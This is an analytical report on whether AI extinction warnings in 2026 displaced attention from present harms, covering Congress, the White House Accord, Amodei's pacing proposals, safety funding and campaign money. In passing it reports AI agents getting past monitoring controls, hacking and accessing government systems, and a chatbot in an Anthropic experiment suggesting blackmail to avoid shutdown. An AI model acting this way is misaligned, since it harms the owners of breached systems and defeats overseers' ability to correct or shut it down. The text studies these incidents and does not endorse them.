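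Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments give comparatively little attention to safety, although they graded half of the strategies medium-high or high. The conclusion fits the public statements better than the strategies, and it is best supported for structural risks. Their sample leans towards governments that are already active on AI, because most African countries have no national strategy. They also left out some statements because of language and translation issues.

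They argue almost the reverse of the distraction claim. They think governments should do more about long-term risks, which they say are neglected partly because near-term risks are easier to deal with, since those have identifiable victims and fit existing regulations. They also reject the idea that safety is a luxury for countries that still lack reliable electricity, because disinformation and surveillance are already problems there.

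The African strategies show that governments do not automatically put present harms first when extinction is off the agenda. Six of the fourteen gave little attention to any kind of safety. These countries differ from the United States and Britain in too many ways for a direct comparison, since most are poorer and few build advanced AI. But the same hope of growth dominates the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, and it seems to draw more attention away from present harms than extinction does.

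### Laws on paper and laws in force

Many of the measures in this record had no practical effect by the end of August 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026), and Colorado's new law takes effect the same month. The audits in the Illinois bill would begin in 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, says the Act will not apply in full until 2028.

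Colorado's first law, the broadest American attempt to prevent discrimination by software, appeared in tallies of AI legislation for two years but never took effect. Even a law in force may do little if nobody enforces it. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new law, so its effect on job applicants will depend on that office's staff and priorities. A safety plan published under SB 53 is useful only if someone competent reads it and can act when the developer departs from it. Comparing what governments have done about the two kinds of risk would require records of inspections, fines and court cases, which barely exist yet for most of these laws.

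## A case study of autumn 2026, when extinction warnings reached Washington

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and members of Congress began talking urgently about human extinction. By the end of November, President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary safety agreement, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Anthropic's chief executive had outlined a federal law. The episode is a useful test of the distraction claim because the warnings began on a definite date, so we can compare what officials did about them with what happened on other AI harms in the same weeks.

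### A resignation and a short session of Congress

Coxon had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. According to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said the two companies were focused on beating each other and were not acting responsibly. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's value rose.

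Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years. These posts were news mainly because of who wrote them, since surveys had shown for years that many AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something nearly as bad at 10 percent or more.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would make developers build a "kill switch" into any AI system so that a person could shut it down. Such a switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and in July OpenAI had the means to stop its agents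 but did not know it needed to. Moran himself urged caution that week, writing that "we need AI to flourish".

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further, saying that he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. It would not regulate anything itself, but it would give Congress one place to learn about the subject. Some members disliked the idea because the new panel might take work from existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to pursue it.

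Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, followed by a six-week recess. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson instead planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Senate Commerce Committee members from both parties were negotiating over AI legislation, and that OpenAI was the most supportive company. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus a week after Coxon's post, and Trump still opposed regulation.

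### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that month (Amodei, 2026). It gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models, neither of them a probability of extinction. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

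His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and he expected it to grow as AI became more powerful unless companies added safeguards. That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction and below the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth claim.

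His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, the outside experts whose independence Karpf doubted. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
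- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that anyone complied.

Amodei distinguishes this "pacing" from a pause, since companies would go on training models. He writes that he did not support slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from the extra time. With today's models, he argues, an extra year or two would be much more valuable. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but it overlooks the time needed to build institutions. Congress could have used the three years since 2023 to create an inspectorate and train its staff, and the evaluators Amodei now wants would have had legal powers from the start.

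### The Accord of 29 September

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump invited technology executives to the White House and published an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Besides Trump and Amodei, the signatories were Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

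1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company corrects any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
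4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and oversees any repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Trump called the agreement, known as the Accord, "morally binding", but it was still voluntary at the start of December. The auditors report to the company's own board, and a company that ignored their reports would be breaking a promise rather than a law. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into "laws or regulations" over time.

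Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices already existed. OpenAI had controls like those in the first layer, but its agents got past them. The Accord's main contribution is therefore the checking. An internal team like the one in the second layer might have noticed that OpenAI was testing hacking agents without the monitoring it used elsewhere. An outside auditor might have noticed too, depending on how much the company let it see. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but an outside auditor may see much less than someone who works in the building every day.

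None of the four layers slows anyone down, so Amodei did not get his main request. He signed anyway and told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Johnson, who attended, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

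Trump also signed an executive order that day. Unlike the Accord, it binds federal agencies, but it governs only the terms they use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump asked Congress to write the new term into law. If Congress does, a bill to ban superintelligence, such as the one Sanders and Casar announced, would have to define the term carefully to avoid appearing to ban all chatbots.

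Outside groups had mixed reactions to the Accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions unanswered. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement, reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

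The administration moved briefly in that direction with China. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. But by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline would be useful if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, but it would not limit what either country builds.

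### The midterms and a second essay

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Many had already described AI as an issue for after the election. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender in September that it should be a top priority of the next Congress. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

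Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found little sign that AI had decided races outside some local contests and ballot measures, so the election result was not a vote on extinction. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's badly. Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although Trump would still have to sign it.

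In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave an early outline of five principles that such legislation could contain. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and the industry would pace its progress at the frontier. The first three principles resemble what companies or states already do. The other two would let a government limit how fast a company improves its technology, which goes far beyond the Accord.

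Amodei's framing in the essay also differs considerably from that of his own staff. He objects to treating AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what builders and governments do. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken some voluntary steps towards the other principles.

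| Measure | What it does or would do | Standing at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu-Moran bill | Requires developers to build in a kill switch | Introduced; lapses in January unless passed |
| Sanders-Casar plan | Pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence | Announced in September |
| Select committee | Gives one panel in Congress responsibility for studying AI | Proposed |
| Embedded evaluators | Place outside experts inside AI companies | Voluntary; begun at Anthropic |
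| White House Accord | Sets up four layers of controls and audits in each company | Voluntary |
| Order on "super intelligence" | Changes the government's term for AI | Binding on federal agencies |
| Hotline with China | Lets the two governments report incidents to each other | Announced |
| Amodei's five principles | Add audits and speed limits to federal law | Outline only |

### What happened to present harms in the same weeks

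Work on AI's present harms continued in Congress in September, when it should have suffered if extinction warnings crowd it out. In the House, the only AI-related bill that Johnson planned to bring to a vote in the last days before the recess concerned data centres, whose effect on electricity bills was already a political issue. None of the proposals about extinction reached the floor. Other members continued to introduce surveillance bills. That month Nextgov/FCW, where Robles reported on the Accord, listed bills on the use of AI under Section 702, a foreign-intelligence law, and on abuse of licence-plate readers.

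Voters also kept paying attention to local problems. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. This is good evidence that voters still cared about data centres after eight weeks of extinction headlines. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump backed more data centres on the day of the Accord, so opponents of data centres gained little in the White House.

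The Federal Trade Commission was applying stronger pressure than anything in the Accord, because a company can decline to sign an accord but must answer a subpoena or fight it in court. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry began in the summer, before Coxon resigned, and relies on the commission's existing power over unfair and deceptive practices.

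A lawsuit went further in combining the two concerns. On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Extinction warnings gave consumer advocates an argument they would otherwise have lacked, although no court has yet accepted it.

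Some evidence supports the other side. The Accord names hacking, biology and chemistry, but not hiring, privacy, jobs or children. An executive could keep every promise in it and still sell biased hiring software. If Trump or Congress comes to treat the Accord as the whole of AI policy, people with complaints about the omitted areas will be worse off.

A select committee could have a similar effect. Solender quotes the top Democrat on one committee, who thought Coxon was wrong but supported the new panel because it would be "a waste" to have committee staff learn about AI in depth when a panel could "do that work for me". If other members think the same way, the committees that handle labour or civil rights may develop less expertise on AI, and attention to those issues will depend on which subjects the new panel chooses. That would be a real case of distraction, and historians could find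 evidence of it in staffing records and hearing schedules.

The case gives the distraction claim little support. Solender mentions no bill on present harms that was set aside because of the warnings. But the case is a weak test of effects on legislation, since hardly any AI bill could have passed with four days of House business left, whichever harm it addressed. The first half of 2027 will be a better test, because the new majority will have time to pass some AI bills but not all.

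### Why Washington reacted when it did

The speed of the reaction in Congress is the best evidence that the framing mattered. Dozens of members demanded action within three days of Coxon's post, and many cited what Anthropic's staff had said. The Hugging Face attack had been public since July but had not produced a reaction on that scale.

The incidents had much more influence than the extinction warnings on what officials agreed to. The Accord includes a promise to stop models from entering technical systems in unintended ways, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did that summer. Basu calls the Accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. In late September Nextgov/FCW reported more incidents that could worry even legislators who did not believe the extinction warnings. OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange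 Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

Faster progress in AI also contributed. Coxon accused the companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan reported, and Amodei cited the faster progress as a reason to slow down. Researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years have more reason to resign over it than those who expect it in 2060.

Years of lobbying had given politicians proposals to choose from. Amodei had testified to a Senate committee in July 2023, and Anthropic had long supported required risk assessments. California already required safety plans, and Illinois legislators had passed a bill calling for outside audits. The Senate Commerce talks advanced within a week of Coxon's post, so they had presumably started before it. The election also shaped the response, because Democrats who expected to win had a reason to wait for their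 own majority.

Most likely, the incidents and years of lobbying determined what people proposed, and Congress paid attention when it did because of the extinction warnings. This judgement is based on the order of events, and interviews with the people involved could overturn it. Members of Congress might say, for example, that they had planned to act in September anyway. Trump's aides might say that he called the executives in because of the hacking, or because the heads of rival companies were criticizing each other in public.

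### Dismissals, promises and law

Some people rejected the warnings outright. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong also said that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker, both sceptics of extinction scenarios, published replies, and other critics called the warnings marketing. The administration mostly did not argue about the probability of extinction. Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

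A more common complaint in Washington was that the warnings had produced very little. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings had met "political intransigence", and Basu summarised the terms of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The administration's own plans were also hard to examine. In October Democrats were still pressing the White House about an unpublished AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Trump also spoke of a ten-person safety committee and an "AI czar", though appointing them would not in itself give them powers.

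The complaint is accurate for these three months, but three months is little time to pass a federal law. Even with one party in control throughout, California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio called AI regulation "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted it, but Sanders, Amodei and Trump agree that somebody should check AI systems and disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop them. Sanders wants a pause, Amodei wants speed limits but no pause, and Trump wants companies to supervise themselves.

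The Accord could make a law easier or harder to pass. Companies that have already hired auditors lose little if Congress makes audits compulsory, and they may even want their competitors to face the same cost. But a president who has declared that the industry polices itself has a reason to veto a bill. Much will depend on whether the companies publish what their auditors find. If they don't, neither Congress nor the public will be able to tell whether the companies kept their promises.

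## Money, motives and who gains from extinction warnings

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to issue his warning, but other people stand to gain from talk of extinction. Funders expect to give well over a billion dollars to AI safety work in 2026. Critics accuse AI companies of using extinction warnings to sell products, hide present harms and shape regulation in their own favour. Public records show fairly well who paid for what but reveal little about motives, so the best test of most of these accusations is how the companies behaved.

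### Grants for catastrophic risk and for present harms

The fullest public list of grants is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Its figures, many of them estimates, are meant to include only each funder's giving to AI safety. The table shows the six largest funders on the list and, for comparison, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations concerned with AI's current effects on people.

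| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Safety research, security, training and policy, plus a wider fund for global catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Protection against biological and cyber attacks, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Projects on frontier AI, mostly chosen for wealthy donors |
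| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| Humanity AI | First grants due in autumn | $100 million (yearly average) | Democracy, education, culture, work, security |

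The 13 funders on Manifund's list gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its funding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people).

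The Humanity AI coalition has promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant alone is $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation, Resolution. In May 2026 Humanity AI announced the first $18 million from a shared fund and had awarded $8 million of it, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Nine groups received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute and the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded (Causeartist, *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*, 2026).

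The total for catastrophic risk is about 18 times the total for present harms, but the real gap is smaller. Unions, universities and civil rights groups also pay for work on present harms, and nobody seems to keep a similar list for them. The categories also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's plans include AI's effects on young people, and the Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave $450,000 to meetings of scientists on AI risk (Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). Even after a generous correction, catastrophic risk probably has several times as much private money as present harms.

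### Where the money would have gone otherwise

Coefficient's other giving suggests that most of its AI money was not taken from work on present harms. It gave over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Its giving outside AI grew from roughly $650 million to roughly $1 billion. Much of that goes to global health and farm animal welfare, and Coefficient recently committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which funds programmes that save lives cheaply (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, GiveWell, 2026). If these donors had never heard of AI risk, they would most likely have funded work on malaria or the welfare of farmed chickens instead.

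The funders' history supports the same conclusion. Donors to AI ethics and donors to extinction risk were already largely separate in the 2010s. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* describes $26 million for a programme on AI ethics at Harvard and MIT between 2017 and 2022, and $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders had all been in the field for a long time. The warnings can therefore hardly have drawn many donors away from other AI causes by then.

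A direct trade-off is more likely at the OpenAI Foundation, where a single budget funds work on engineered plagues, model safety and harm to young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants, so outsiders could not see how it had divided the money.

AI safety may be shorter of people than of money. A recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent. Coefficient also encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. A computer scientist who might have studied biased software could therefore take a better-paid job in alignment, even if no donor moved money from one field to the other. Researchers' job histories would show how often this happens.

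Much more money may come from the AI companies themselves. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $40 billion. As The Next Web points out, independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on how highly investors valued AI companies.

Some conflicts of interest already exist. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife provide most of Coefficient's money, and he was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient is a major funder of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. These ties are a reason to want investigators with other sources of income, though they don't show that anyone altered a finding. In October, Coefficient said that by default it would donate any shares it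 acquires in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis accepts no money from large AI companies or their employees.

### Researchers, fellows and video makers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the non-technical side grew much faster. The count covers organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contribute significantly to it, and a commenter thought it missed dozens of groups. Even twice the 2025 total would be small beside the nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers whom O'Donovan's team contacted for its survey.

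A few hundred people can still matter if they work close to lawmakers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Its fellows work on AI, biotechnology and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks (Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026)). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that some fellows have worked on policies that matter to effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and many people in it fear an AI catastrophe. To test the distraction claim, researchers would need to know which bills the fellows worked on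 and what other work their offices dropped to make room for those bills.

Safety groups also pay online video creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required members to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, including job losses and catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month for such work. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million on a single paid collaboration.

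Alarming content does better in that market. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Berkeley meeting that one of his videos had flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

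### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies and their backers spent heavily on opposing sides of the midterm elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another leading donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

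Whether safety money is separate from industry money depends on how "industry" is defined. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic as part of the industry, and says AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the election. By that definition, safety money is part of industry money. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

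The most expensive contest was a Democratic U.S. House primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts their combined spending lower, at $21.3 million. Either way, the pro-safety network spent more and lost, although the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

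Leading the Future did little better in November. It spent $4.8 million, its most in any competitive race, backing a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that the super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. He also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

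### Warnings as advertising

Many critics think a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Gary Marcus wrote in September 2026 that investors "toss in billions more" whenever somebody warns that AI will kill us all. In their book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna accept that some people who sign warnings are sincere, but say that others, including Musk and Altman, want to raise money for their companies. They summarize their view as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster," according to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*.

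To confirm that extinction warnings attract investment, critics would need pitches that use extinction as a selling point, investors who say it persuaded them, or a pattern of investment following warnings rather than better models. Marcus offers no such evidence, and the industry's revenue gives investors a simpler reason to pay. The Campaign Legal Center reports that American AI revenue was about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, had already passed $100 billion in 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) correctly observes that the warnings have not hurt business, but this does not show that they helped.

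Most AI advertisements don't present the technology as dangerous. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, studied more than 70 commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and personal empowerment. One exception, a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's assistant Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, was a joke about the fear of AI. Serazio's main argument is that warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it. This is plausible for investors, who want a technology that changes everything, but less so for a hospital or bank that wants one it can control.

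### Warnings as cover for present harms

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story and set the terms of debate. He complains that journalists hardly asked whether Coxon and Hubinger were qualified to predict the end of humanity, and assumed that the people who build AI must know best. His criticism of the coverage is fair, since skill at training models does not make someone an expert on war or government. But Ball's own examples include Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, so the industry may have adopted the story but did not originate it.

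The accusation that extinction warnings are a deliberate cover requires evidence of intent, such as an internal message proposing to talk about extinction to avoid questions about bias, or a lobbyist using superintelligence to argue against a bill on hiring software. No such evidence seems to have come to light. The clearest effort to weaken laws on present harms comes from Leading the Future, whose allies ridicule people who fear extinction as "doomers". It wants to override state AI laws, many of which concern children, deepfakes and privacy. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the industry's super PACs also aimed to punish lawmakers who promoted state rules.

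Extinction warnings could still draw attention away from present harms without anyone planning it. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch object that large grants for aligning superhuman AI help make superintelligence seem more urgent than corporate accountability or the environment. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace "AI safety" or reject it, although AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her account fits the general turn against regulation in 2025 better than the idea that the warnings are deliberate cover.

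### Whether companies tried to capture the rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that should restrain them. In the version Alexander calls the most popular, AI companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will trust only a few large firms to build AI. A 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society*, summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that safety rules are especially easy for powerful companies to exploit. Evidence of capture would be large companies supporting rules that small rivals cannot afford while resisting rules that bind large companies.

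In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable AI models. A licensing requirement can keep newcomers out. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI had also been lobbying for lighter rules while publicly asking for more regulation, according to an article quoted in the blog post *AIs and alignment with human values*.

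California's SB 1047 is a better test because it was a real bill that would have imposed costs on companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though they should have welcomed it if they wanted strict safety rules as a barrier to competitors. Anthropic, the company most associated with warnings, asked legislators to remove penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After they made some of the changes it wanted, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed SB 53, a narrower law.

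These laws also spared small rivals. SB 1047 applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the strictest duties in SB 53 fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Among the companies the laws cover, the burden is proportionally heavier for smaller ones. A $5 million audit would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million project but only 0.05 percent to that of a $10 billion one. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander estimated in an essay about competition with China that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 percent to training costs. That is too little to keep out a well-funded competitor.

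Amodei's proposed limits on how fast companies may improve their models deserve more suspicion than SB 53, because they would protect whichever company was ahead when they took effect, and Anthropic is among the leaders. One way to test that suspicion would be to see whether Anthropic accepted a version that restrained the most advanced company first. The best-documented attempt so far to shape regulation in the companies' interest is Leading the Future's campaign for lighter rules, which did not rely on extinction warnings.

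### Warnings that feed a race

People who describe AI as powerful enough to end humanity may convince governments that they must get it before their rivals do. Officials citing the danger as a reason to speed up would confirm this, as would records showing that warnings led to new programmes. President Trump's talk of winning at superintelligence is weak evidence, because AI's economic and military promise alone could have inspired it.

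The evidence is stronger for the companies. Bostrom's book helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's early investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety. A commenter on Akash's Effective Altruism Forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* concluded that the safety community "has created the AGI race". The commenter mentioned a Peking University professor who had urged China to go all-in to beat the United States, but attributed that appeal to the success of ChatGPT, not to a warning. The charge of creating the race therefore fits the companies that people worried about AI helped to build better than it fits their warnings.

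Alexander's history of OpenAI shows how good intentions could end this way. In 2017 Amodei, then an employee, hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of laboratories that might avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei later left and founded a competitor, perhaps expecting a more careful company to improve the outcome, but this also added another company to the race he had feared. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy" with AI companies.

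### The critique of the movement's ideology

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace this willingness to build AI to a set of beliefs they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ, but Gebru and Torres argue that they share people, ideas and the hope that technology will remake humanity.

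Torres (2026) argues in *AI Safety, Explained* that Bostrom and others wanted advanced technology to create a vast future civilisation of posthumans, some of them living as computer simulations. They began to study existential risk because the same technology might kill everyone first. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes never reaching that future, so refusing to build superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe. On this reading, "aligned" AI means AI that delivers the utopia. Torres calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist" because posthumans would replace people like us.

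The history is largely right, and it helps explain why some people who fear superintelligence still want somebody to build it. But the critique does not show that the danger is imaginary, since people can reject Bostrom's utopia entirely and still not want a machine to kill their children. Some worried people do not share the ideology, including many of the academics in AI Impacts' surveys. The ideology matters most where a few believers control large budgets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organization entered AI safety because a low probability of a very large outcome justified the attention, reasoning that many taxpayers might not accept from a government.

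### Scott Alexander's reply

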